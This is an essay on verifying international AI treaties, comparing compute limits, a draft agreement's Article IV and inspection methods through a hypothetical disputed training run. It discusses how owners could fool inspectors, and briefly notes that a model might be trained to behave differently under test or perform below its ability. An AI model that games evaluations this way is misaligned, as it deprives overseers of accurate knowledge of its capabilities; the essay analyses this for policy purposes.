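In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that could stifle the technology, while Xi called for coordination to keep it under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China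 Safety Coordination* (2026).

The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This rule covers how armed forces use a finished model, and a state could obey it without telling anyone what it trains. Bessent also said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which does not suggest much interest in a shared limit.

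On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain wants to agree during its 2027 G20 presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. Humans should be able to notice when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents, and independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The fourth is that AI should be "built for science and medicine and kept out of the hands of bad actors". None of them limits training, but the fourth is about purpose and would be the hardest to check.

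Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. Getting that support for anything binding looks difficult after what Trump said in Shenzhen.

### Limits on the size of a run

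Researchers and campaigners have gone much further than governments. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which would forbid training runs above a certain size: *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues), *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). The other four focus on how to check compliance and leave the limit unspecified.

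| Proposal | Forbidden above | Licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ FLOP of post-training | 10²² FLOP, or a cluster of 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No separate threshold |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP, or 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP, or 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

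Post-training is any training after pre-training, including fine-tuning. The highest limit, 10²⁷ FLOP, is a thousand times the lowest, 10²⁴ FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, would pass the lowest limit in about seven hours and the highest in about 290 days. By Epoch AI's estimate, the training run for Grok 4 used 500 times the lowest limit and half the highest. Scher and colleagues would therefore forbid training runs of a size that leading companies already carry out. Miotti and colleagues would allow them under licence, as would Aguirre.

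The strict limits depend on the size of a training run, regardless of its purpose. Purpose could matter for runs below those limits, because a licensing authority can ask what the applicant intends to do. Miotti and colleagues would also require a licence for any change that makes a finished model more capable, even if the change takes little computation. This works as a capability rule, since it depends on what the model can do after the change.

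### A draft article with exceptions for named uses

One draft treaty, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, does name permitted uses. Its *Article IV* forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP, the same limits as in Scher and colleagues' proposal. States may conduct runs below 10²² FLOP without reporting them, but must report each run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance to an international agency, the ISIA.

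The report must include all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP. The state must also let the agency's staff see all the data under supervision, and the agency can refuse the run if it doesn't get enough access. If the agency doesn't answer within 30 days, the state may go ahead, though the agency can extend this period by giving notice. The agency may monitor the run and ask for checkpoints (saved copies of the model), including the final one. If monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the agency can order a pause.

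None of these steps depends on what the owner says the run is for. The agency examines the code, the data and the model's abilities, and it can pause even a run that really is meant for medical use if the model turns out to be dangerous.

The article ends with an exception based on purpose. The agency's Executive Council may, by a two-thirds vote, authorise "specific carveouts for activities such as safety evaluations, self‑driving vehicles, medical technology", and for other activities carried out in ways the director-general considers safe. A carve-out can allow a run above 10²⁴ FLOP under the agency's oversight, or create a presumption of approval for a smaller one. This is much tighter than the ABM Treaty's exception for space-tracking radars, which any government could invoke by itself. The owner of a training run needs other governments' votes before starting, and the agency supervises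 the largest runs.

"Medical technology" could still mean either a model that only reads X-rays or a general model that a health ministry plans to use in hospitals. To make the exception checkable, a council would have to add conditions, for example on the data the owner may use or the tasks the model must be unable to do. The article leaves the monitoring details to an annex that nobody has written yet.

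### Chip counts and power use

An inspector would first ask how many chips the owner has and how heavily they are used. States could keep a register of AI chips, follow random samples of them from the factory to the data centre, and meter each server's power supply. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and its catalogue of large data centres shows the location of about 15 percent of all 20.2 million.

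Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a determined state could hide a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips. How much this matters depends on the treaty's compute limit. At the speed assumed above, 10,000 chips would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in three days but would take about eight years to pass 10²⁷.

At a declared site, inspectors can compare the time the chips spent working with the time the declared run should have taken. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives this formula:

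chip-hours needed = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves on useful work. Take a declared run of 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ per hour, and suppose that the inspectors assume a utilisation of 40 percent:

3.5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (3.6 × 10¹⁸ × 0.4) ≈ 2.4 × 10⁸ chip-hours

If the meters recorded far more than 240 million chip-hours, the owner must have used the chips for something else as well. But that figure depends on the assumed utilisation. If the owner's engineers secretly achieved 50 percent, the run would need only about 194 million chip-hours. The owner could use the other 49 million for undeclared work, which at 50 percent comes to almost 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly 90 times the lowest proposed limit. Inspectors could avoid this by assuming a high utilisation, but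 then an honest owner with less skilled engineers would seem to be hiding something. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests offering such owners technical help, perhaps with payment.

Good accounts of this kind could show that an owner did not fit a second, secret run into the same data centre, but they do not show what the declared run was for.

### Patterns in power and network traffic

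Workload classification means inferring what kind of work chips are doing from patterns in their power use and network traffic. During training, the chips repeatedly process a batch of data and then combine their updates to the model's weights, so their activity tends to rise and fall in step. Chips that answer users' questions work more independently. Inspectors could record these patterns with sensors on the power supply or taps on the cables between servers, and compare them with recordings of known workloads on similar chips.

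The regular pattern of a large training run could expose some false declarations, such as an owner's claim that a data centre only serves a finished medical model to hospitals. Inspectors might also be able to tell AI from other heavy computing that runs on the same chips, such as physics simulations.

An owner trying to deceive inspectors might squeeze a workload into fewer chip-hours while preserving its normal pattern, and use the time saved for something else. If the manufacturer is working with the owner, the chips that inspectors use for comparison might also contain hidden alterations. Even without deception, some readings fit more than one kind of work. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a model produces answers and then learns from how good they were, so much of the training looks like ordinary use.

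The distinction between training and use also matters less than it once did. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that reasoning models can gain new capabilities by computing for longer when they answer, without a new training run. Even when inspectors know that a run is training, they can't learn much about its purpose from the pattern. Two runs with the same code on the same chips look alike from outside, even if one model is being trained on medical journals and the other on hacking manuals.

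### Declared data and code

The training data is the most direct technical evidence of a run's purpose. A model trained only on radiological images is meant for working with them. If an owner declares that a run is for radiology but most of the data is computer code, the owner needs to explain the mismatch.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes several ways to examine datasets too large for people to read. Inspectors could check whether words and symbols occur about as often as expected in the declared kind of data. They could ask the owner to show where a random sample came from, for example by pointing to its place in a public dataset. They could also have another AI model look for material that seems out of place or disguised, such as encoded biological sequences. Finally, they could check that the code has the normal structure of training software and does nothing unexplained.

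Rules about data could replace some rules about purpose. For example, a treaty that restricted models specialised for military purposes might limit the use of weapons data. That would give inspectors something to measure, but according to the same work, small models may be enough for narrow military tasks, and those models could fall below any practical threshold.

Small amounts of data are another difficulty. The methods it covers might verify a rule about 90 percent of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it. Suppose that one document in 100,000 concerns weapon design and an inspector examines 10,000 documents at random. The chance of missing all of the weapons documents is

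(1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

or 90 percent. A targeted search would do better if the inspector knew what to look for and the owner had not disguised it.

The owners of most of the largest runs would also have little to hide in their data, because general models learn from material across the whole internet. An inspector could confirm every document in such a dataset and learn only that the owner was training a general model. Declared data therefore reveals more about the purpose of a narrow model than about the purpose of the general models that treaty proposals mainly address.

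### Re-running part of the computation

All of this assumes that the owner used the declared code and data. Inspectors can test that by repeating part of the run. The owner saves checkpoints at regular intervals during training. The inspectors choose pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random, load the first of each pair onto chips they trust, and run the declared code on the declared data. If the result matches the second checkpoint, apart from small random differences between chips, the declaration for that segment is probably true.

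The inspectors need only a sample. Suppose the owner divides a run into 1,000 segments and falsifies 50 of them. The chance that 60 randomly chosen segments include no false one is about

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05

so the inspectors would have a 95 percent chance of catching the fraud. They would also have repeated 6 percent of the run, which for a run of 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is about 2 × 10²⁵, more than two of the proposals would allow anyone to use for a whole run. More frequent checkpoints make the segments shorter and the check much cheaper.

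Sampling works badly if the owner needs to falsify only a few segments. In a gluing attack, the owner joins pieces of separate runs and presents them as one. Only the joints are false, so a sample of 60 segments from a run of 1,000 with one joint has a 6 percent chance of including it. Inspectors would need a test that takes less computation, so that they could apply it to every segment.

An owner might also try to write a history for a model that it trained in some other way. It could choose data that pushes the weights towards the values it wants, or submit "training" code that copies finished weights out of the data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists defences against both. Inspectors could make the owner start from random weights and present the data in random order, which ruins any carefully arranged sequence. They could require each update to have the form

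new weights = old weights + a simple function of the gradients

where the gradients are the calculated directions in which to adjust the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. Code that simply copied in finished weights would not fit. These defences have had only limited experimental tests, and random order does not suit reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own data as it goes.

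If the method worked perfectly, it would show that a particular program, run on particular data, produced a particular model. The computation is exactly the same whether the owner plans to give the model to a hospital or to an intelligence agency, so the method could not show what the owner will do with it. The other technical checks have the same limit because they examine only the run and the model.

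### Tests of checkpoints

Inspectors who receive a checkpoint can also test what the model does. They can ask it to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, or give it some software and see whether it finds a way to break in. If they test checkpoints throughout the run, they can see an ability emerging and act before training ends. Daley notes that if a treaty body detects a forbidden run only after the owner has finished and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning.

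A failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one. If a model declared for medicine is excellent at breaking into computers, inspectors know it is suitable for a forbidden use, whatever its owner intends. If the model passes, the owner might have trained it to behave differently under test, or supplied code that routes safety questions to a more harmless model. The owner might also add the missing ability later. Under *Article IV*, later training of up to 10²³ FLOP would be lawful, though the owner would have to report anything above 10²². A cluster of 1,000 chips at the speed assumed above could do 10²² FLOP in about seven hours, so an owner could do a fair amount of unreported fine-tuning.

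The deeper difficulty is that many abilities are useful for both permitted and forbidden purposes. Suppose a general model is very good at finding mathematical weaknesses in digital signatures, which let a computer confirm who sent a message or a piece of software. A researcher could use the model to check a new signature scheme before anyone adopts it, and publish any flaw so the designers can fix or withdraw the scheme.

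An intelligence agency would want the same ability to find weaknesses in systems its adversaries already use, and would keep the results to itself. A test could show that the model was good at this kind of mathematics, but the difference between research and attack would lie in which system the user chose and whom the user told about the results.

### People who know the plan

People who work on a project may know things about its purpose that no instrument can measure. A large AI project can involve hundreds of employees, some of whom would know whether a "medical" model had a military customer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers as additional sources of evidence. One suggestion is for the owner to regularly send all relevant employees to a nearby building that the inspectors control, for visits of equal length, so that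 the owner can't tell who reported something.

Evidence from employees, such as testimony or internal documents, depends on what they know and how loyal they are. A state could tell most of its engineers that they were building a general model and tell only a few officials about the military plan. It could also change its plans after the interviews. Still, such evidence could show that a declared purpose was false at the time, which power readings are unlikely to reveal.

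### What inspectors would learn about everything else

Inspectors see more of the owner's secrets as they get closer to evidence of purpose. Daley applies to AI an argument that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman make about why arms control is rare. A state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses in the rival that the state could exploit in a war. This conflict is worst where remote monitoring isn't enough and the same building houses both permitted and forbidden work.

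Daley's historical example is the nuclear test ban. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year on its territory, and the United States asked for seven. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites, and Moscow feared they would spy. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

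He also cites Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare missile silos with biological weapons. A silo is large, immobile and distinctive. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and may stand in a factory full of trade secrets unrelated to weapons. A cluster of AI chips is partly like each. It is a large industrial site with an obvious power supply, but one owner may use it for research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military work.

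An inspector who studied such a cluster closely enough to check a declaration could learn how fast a state can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites support its armed forces. Even a series of reports stating only that each run was lawful would reveal how often a laboratory starts new experiments. The owner also has to consider what a rival with better AI might deduce from the stored records a few years later.

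Daley fears a vicious circle. An owner worried about spying restricts the data it provides, and the other side becomes less sure that the owner is complying. Opponents of the treaty then demand more intrusive inspection, which increases the worry about spying. Better instruments don't necessarily help, since they may also be better at extracting secrets. He has no AI treaty to test this argument on, but the test ban talks fit it reasonably well.

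Under a treaty that required states to declare training runs above a certain size, inspectors would mainly need to know how much computation took place. A dispute over purpose would be harder to settle. To prove that a model was for medicine, its owner might have to show inspectors the training data, the code, the model and perhaps the plans for using it. These include some of the owner's most valuable secrets.

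*Article IV* deals with this largely through trust in the agency. The state hands over code and checkpoints, and the agency promises "robust security practices" and keeps the information to itself unless it finds a violation. Daley objects to such promises because "trust the inspector" is "not a security architecture". If the agency does find a violation, it must give every party enough information to judge the case. It could then have to choose between persuading others and keeping secrets, as the United States did with its missile flight data.

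### A jointly secured data centre

One proposal is to test the secret material in a place where neither side can cheat easily, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls a trusted cluster. The inspectors supply, guard and operate the chips, so they know the results are genuine. The owner controls the surrounding building, checks everyone who leaves and may line the walls to block radio signals. Large amounts of code, data and model weights can enter, but only a short answer comes out, such as whether a segment matched the declaration or the model passed a test.

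The cluster could be small compared with the site it is used to check. If a training run took 100,000 chips 100 days, 1,000 chips working as efficiently could repeat a thousandth of it in about ten days.

The two sides would still have to agree on how much each may know about the tests. If the owner sees the questions in advance, it can train the model to pass. If it doesn't, it can't be sure the questions aren't designed to extract secrets. Reporting only "pass" or "fail" reduces this risk considerably because each result reveals so little, although repeated tests would reveal more.

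Some chips could make a separate building less necessary. Their Confidential Computing feature lets several parties encrypt their data and release it only to a program they have all approved. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy tools, to test a model for safety without exposing secrets. But the protection depends on the chip, which a rival country may have designed or may possess. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing technologies.

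A trusted cluster would make tests of data and checkpoints more acceptable to the owner. Inspectors who must count the owner's chips would still learn its computing capacity, and the cluster would not reveal what the owner plans to do next.

### How ready the methods are

Governments could start using some of these methods soon, but the more informative technical checks still need research.

| Method | What exists | What is missing |
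|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and power use | Ordinary electricity meters and chip ownership data | Tamper-resistant sensors and reliable estimates of efficient use |
| Workload classification | Known differences between kinds of computing | Tests against owners who disguise their work |
| Declared data and code | Statistical checks and AI models that can inspect data | Reliable detection of small or disguised amounts of data |
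| Partial re-running | Limited experiments | Defences against new ways of faking a run |
| Tests of checkpoints | Safety tests and a small confidential pilot | Better tests and a secure place to run them |
| Interviews and whistleblowing | Long experience in other fields | Evidence that they work against a determined state |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) expects that owners could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about sites that inspectors already know. They argue that if the other checks leave doubt, inspectors can have the owner switch the chips off and confirm that they stay off. A shutdown would stop a permitted run as well as a forbidden one, so a state that wants to train medical models would get little from an agreement that often relied on shutdowns.

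Interest in the necessary research is growing. According to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for pacing AI development. In November, Chinese and Western researchers jointly published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which discusses how to turn broad aims into claims that inspectors can check and concludes that the methods vary in maturity.

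States could test these methods together before they agree on any limit. The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators later used in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's verification system. Daley takes this as evidence that joint testing can come before political agreement, but thinks there will be far less time with AI. He suggests short rounds of tests, beginning with parallel national or unofficial exercises, to find out what each method can detect, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning.

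## A disputed training run judged under each kind of rule

In this invented example, a state declares that it will train an AI model for drug discovery and mathematics. The model will have 400 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and will learn from 20 trillion tokens (short pieces of text or other data). A rival state suspects that the real aim is to break into computer systems. Both have signed a treaty on AI, and what the rival must prove depends on the treaty's wording.

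### The size of the run

Engineers estimate the computation in such a run with a simple formula:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the chips multiply each parameter by a number and add the result to a total, which takes two operations. They then work backwards through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more. The declared run therefore needs

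6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The formula leaves out some smaller computations and assumes that every token uses every parameter. In many recent models, each token uses only some of them. If a tenth of the parameters were active for each token, the total compute would be about a tenth as large, so the rival could not work out the size of the run from the size of the model alone.

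Suppose the state has 20,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Together they perform 8 × 10¹⁸, and the run takes

4.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁸) = 6 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 69 days

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, gives the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 chip as 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so the example assumes that the chips run at about 40 percent of that speed.

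The run is 48 times the size at which Scher and colleagues' ban would begin and almost five times Al Ramiah and colleagues' limit. It would pass the lower limit after 35 hours and the higher one after about two weeks. Aguirre would require a licence for it, as would Miotti and colleagues, but their ban on total FLOP begins at about 20 times the run's size.

Miotti and colleagues would also forbid any cluster faster than 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The 20,000 chips stay under this limit if inspectors count useful operations, but exceed it if they count peak speed, which is nearly 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for the whole cluster. In that case, the state could comply by training the same model on 10,000 chips for 139 days.

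The rival can show that the run passed 10²⁵ FLOP without knowing how efficiently the chips work. At peak speed, 20,000 chips could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in 69 days, so they would have to average less than about 8 percent of peak to stay below 10²⁵. The state could still say that the chips were idle or doing something other than training, but arguing over engineering details would not help it.

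### Five rules and their probable results

| Rule | Counterpart in an AI treaty | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose exception | Large runs are lawful for drug discovery | Lawful if drug discovery need only be one of the uses |
| Visible features | Runs must stay below a FLOP limit and take place at a declared site | Banned under two proposals, licensed under two |
| Type rule | If one version of a model shows a forbidden ability, all versions are unlawful | Unlawful if inspectors find the ability in any version |
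| Capability rule | No model may be able to break into well-defended computers | Probably unlawful |
| Reasonableness test | The state must justify the run's size by its objectives | Depends on the quality of the plan |

### Drug discovery as a permitted purpose

Under a purpose exception, the rival would probably start with the training data. On a generous estimate, the state could collect 100 million scientific papers of 10,000 tokens each, which would total 10¹² tokens, or 5 percent of the declared total. The other 95 percent would have to be other material, such as general text, computer code, molecular data or problems written by other AI models.

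The state can truthfully answer that models learn to read and reason from general text, and that mathematicians use computer code to check proofs. The data would therefore fit both the declared purpose and the suspected one.

The argument would then resemble the one about Krasnoyarsk, where space tracking was a real use of the radar but not the only one. If the treaty requires only that drug discovery be among the model's uses, the state wins the dispute even if its army also plans to use the model. If the treaty requires drug discovery and mathematics to be the only uses, the state has to prove that nobody will ever use a general model for anything else, which even an honest state could easily fail to do. Internal plans or testimony from employees might reveal a military customer, but a lack of such evidence would not prove that there was no military customer.

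Scher and colleagues avoid much of this argument by requiring the state to seek permission first. Their technical agency could authorise an exception for medical technology, but the United States and China could each veto it. If the rival were one of them, the state would need its accuser's consent. If the state went ahead without authorisation, it would be presumed under the treaty to have "the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The rival would not have to argue about intent, but a drug laboratory could be presumed to have that aim when nobody there did.

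### A limit on computation

A numerical limit gives the clearest answer. Scher and colleagues defend their limits partly by arguing that numbers prevent disputes over what words mean, and they cite the 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The evidence would be a register of chips and records of their use. The draft also requires the state to keep every cluster larger than 16 H100s at a declared site, and might require that inspectors be able to get there from an international airport within 12 hours.

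These rules could still produce the wrong result. The run is too large under two of the proposals even if the model can do nothing but design harmless medicines. Meanwhile the same limits would allow more and more capable models as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues report that the computation needed for a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of about three a year. At that rate, a run of equal capability would fit under their limit in about three and a half years, because

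48 ÷ 3³·⁵ ≈ 1

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, likewise expects better data and algorithms to keep improving AI under a limit on computation. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, which makes the restriction easier to check. But inspectors would have to find out what those people were working on, which they couldn't do by measuring power use.

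### Models of the same type

A type rule could treat all models descended from the same base weights as one type. If inspectors found that any version could break into well-defended computers, every version would be unlawful, including the one the drug researchers used. The rival would not have to disprove the medical purpose, just as the Americans did not have to disprove the civilian purpose of the radar parts at Gomel.

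The rival would need one test result and proof that one model was derived from another. Fine-tuning usually leaves most weights close to their starting values, so an agency could look for that proof by comparing a model's weights with those of its suspected base model. This may make models easier to identify than missiles. But the agency would need both sets of weights, and the comparison would show that the models are related without showing what either can do.

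*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that INF inspectors had to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside but had a different warhead arrangement. It argues that AI has no comparable method. Current methods for explaining the internal workings of models do not yet give conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept.

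A state could evade the rule by training a new model on the old model's answers. The new weights would share no history with the old ones, but the new model might have many of the same abilities. Dodge and Hochberg (*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, 2026) think the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly trained its model on the outputs of Western ones. If the treaty also counted models trained this way as the same type, it could cover a large part of the industry.

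A rule that depends on tests is also harder to apply to AI models than to missiles. An army needs to fly a missile before relying on it, and other countries can watch the flight. The owner of an AI model can use it without formally testing whether it is good at hacking. If a bad result would make the whole model family unlawful, the owner has a reason not to test, so inspectors would have to run the tests themselves.

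Scher and colleagues also propose a list of approved training methods. Any run above 10²² FLOP could use only methods on the list, whatever the model's purpose. If the state's chemists had invented a better way to feed molecular structures into the model, using it before the agency approved it could make an otherwise permitted run unlawful.

### What the model can do

The state would probably lose under a capability rule, even if it had told the truth. A large model that is good at mathematics is likely to be good at programming too, and a model that programs well can find flaws in software. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its general model Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities. The flaws affected every major operating system and browser, and one was 27 years old, as Dodge and Hochberg recount.

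The negotiators would have to agree on how to measure the ability. The INF Treaty measured a cruise missile's range in its "standard design mode". For an AI model, the equivalent conditions would include the tools it may use, the time it may spend on each problem, and whether testers may fine-tune it first. A model that finds no flaw in ten minutes may find one in ten hours, so the state would want short tests and the rival would want long ones.

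Testers could wrongly clear the model if they chose poor questions or if it performed below its ability. They could also apply the rule correctly and forbid a model that never leaves a secure laboratory and works only on medicines, which would make no one safer.

A model's hacking ability is also harder to judge in advance than the missile's range was. Analysts could estimate the 9M729's range from its length and diameter without seeing it fly, but nobody can work out hacking ability in the same way from a model's parameter and token counts. Scher and colleagues limit computation for that reason.

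### Whether the plan justifies the run

Under the whaling court's test, judges would ask whether the run was reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. They could start with a smaller alternative. A model with 40 billion parameters that learned from 2 trillion tokens would need

6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) = 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

This is a hundredth of the computation in the declared run and below the threshold of every proposed ban. The state would have to explain what drug researchers and mathematicians would gain from a hundred times as much.

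A well-prepared state could give a good answer by training several small models, measuring how well each predicts which molecules bind to a protein, and showing that accuracy is still rising with size. It would also have to explain how accurate the model needs to be, and why. Otherwise its planners could pick an accuracy target to justify the model they already wanted, as Australia suspected Japan's planners of doing to arrive at 850 whales. After the run, the judges could check whether researchers had received the model and whether training had stopped at 20 trillion tokens.

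An honest laboratory might still fail to justify the run's size. Larger models tend to be better at most things, so developers often train the largest one they can afford. This may be the true reason for the run's size, but it is a poor explanation of why drug discovery requires a run that large.

A dishonest state could pass because the same training can serve both purposes. Japan had trouble explaining the extra whales because the research did not seem to need them. In a general model, the data that improves mathematical reasoning may also improve its ability to find weaknesses in encryption. The judges may see no surplus, and a run of a reasonable size for drug discovery could also suit the army.

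The Antarctic case took almost four years, so for a 69-day run the test would be useful mainly in a licence application, before the state starts training.

### Two lawful stages

Russia tested the 9M729 on long flights from a fixed launcher and on short flights from a vehicle. Each set of flights had a lawful explanation by itself. A state could divide an AI model's training in a similar way.

Suppose the agency authorises the drug discovery run, and the state later trains the finished model on 40 billion tokens of attack code and hacking manuals. The extra computation is

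6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹⁰) = 9.6 × 10²² FLOP

This is 0.2 percent of the original run, and the cluster could finish it in three hours and twenty minutes. It is just below the 10²³ FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues set for training an existing model, but the state would still have to report it and obtain approval. Extra training on 4 billion tokens, roughly the text of 30,000 books, would take twenty minutes and also fall below the reporting threshold.

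The specialisation needs so little computation because the model has already learned to program and reason. Russia could likewise keep its flights from the vehicle short because it had already tested the engine over long distances. An inspector who saw only the first stage would find an authorised drug-discovery run, and one who saw only the second would find a run too small to matter. An inspector would have to connect the two stages to learn that the state had made a specialised hacking model.

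The Americans had to show that the same missile had flown from both launchers, and the rival would similarly have to show that the hacking model came from the authorised base model. Under the draft, the agency can ask for the base model's final checkpoint, so it could have something to compare the hacking model with. But the state doesn't have to report the smallest second stage, so the agency may never learn that the hacking model exists. Russia eventually had to put its missile on vehicles and send them to army units, whereas the finished hacking model might never leave a server.

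Counting a model's total training would not solve this, because the second stage adds almost nothing to the total. The agency would need to know about even very small changes to a large authorised model, which would include the hacking version but also every hospital's adaptation of the model to its own records. If the state had published the weights, it could not list the people who were changing them.

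### A run is faster than a radar

Soviet engineers took nine years to bring the Pechora radar into operation, and the construction was visible to satellites. The invented run takes 69 days inside an existing building. Building the data centre is the closest equivalent to building the radar, but it takes much less time. Finke, using figures from Epoch AI, puts the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far at about four months, and the fastest planned construction of a one-gigawatt site at twelve. The 20,000 chips would need only about 20 megawatts. Once they were running, the state could complete five such runs a year without changing anything outside the building.

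A 20-megawatt site is large enough for satellites to find, but the state could spread the chips over twenty sites, with 1,000 chips at each. A site that small can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program for recognising data centres in satellite images. It missed all four sites below 10 megawatts in its sample. Training across many sites is harder, but engineers are reducing how much data the sites need to exchange.

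Arms control procedures are also slow compared with the run. The Vienna Convention normally requires three months' notice, which is longer than the run would take. In the 9M729 dispute, specialists first met sixteen months after the initial American complaint, long enough for seven runs. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that unusual computing activity should automatically trigger an inspection. They point out that governments tend not to demand one when the suspected violator has a powerful protector. An automatic trigger could save months, but it would work only for chips the agency was already monitoring.

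Their comparison with older treaties also shows a staffing problem. They put the pay of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. To judge the state's code quickly, the agency would need such engineers, and the companies it inspects could hire them away.

### Copies and demolition

If each parameter takes two bytes, the finished model occupies

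4 × 10¹¹ × 2 bytes = 800 gigabytes

An employee could carry the trained weights out of the building on a portable drive. Nobody can copy a radar that way, and Russia had to build each additional missile in a factory. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Sastry and colleagues, notes that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

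The largest cluster that the draft by Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored is sixteen H100 chips, which by their figures have 1,280 gigabytes of memory and cost about $500,000 in 2025. The whole model in the example would fit easily in that memory. The cluster could not serve many users, but it might be enough for a small team of hackers.

Once such a copy exists, the treaty has no remedy as sure as the Soviet Union's demolition of the Krasnoyarsk radar, which other countries could see for themselves. Inspectors could watch the state in the example delete the model, but they could not know whether someone had kept another copy.

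The state could also destroy the chips. Under the draft, the agency supervises the destruction and issues a certificate. Until the certificate is issued, the agency treats broken chips as working ones, and the owner may not sell their parts without permission. Nitze and Timbie wanted any settlement over Krasnoyarsk to remove the radar's capability and restore the time needed to rebuild it. Destroying the 20,000 chips would delay another large run if the state could not easily buy more, but it would not remove the capability of a model that someone had copied.

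Scher and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their own plan. It lets existing chips stay in use, so a state that decides to defy the treaty might build a dangerous model before others could respond. If governments dismantled both the chips and the industry that makes them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. That delay would be closer to the lead time the ABM Treaty was meant to protect, but the dismantling would also end most of the permitted uses.

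### Companies as owners

The Soviet government built the Krasnoyarsk radar and also declared its purpose. A company would probably carry out the hypothetical training run, and the government might just repeat the company's description of it. The declaration could then be false without any official having lied, because the company might have hidden a customer or changed its plans after the government filed the declaration.

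Treaties usually bind companies through national law. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 American legislation that applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to private industry. Such a law can oblige a company to keep records and admit inspectors, but the government must be willing to enforce it against a company that it may also regard as a national asset.

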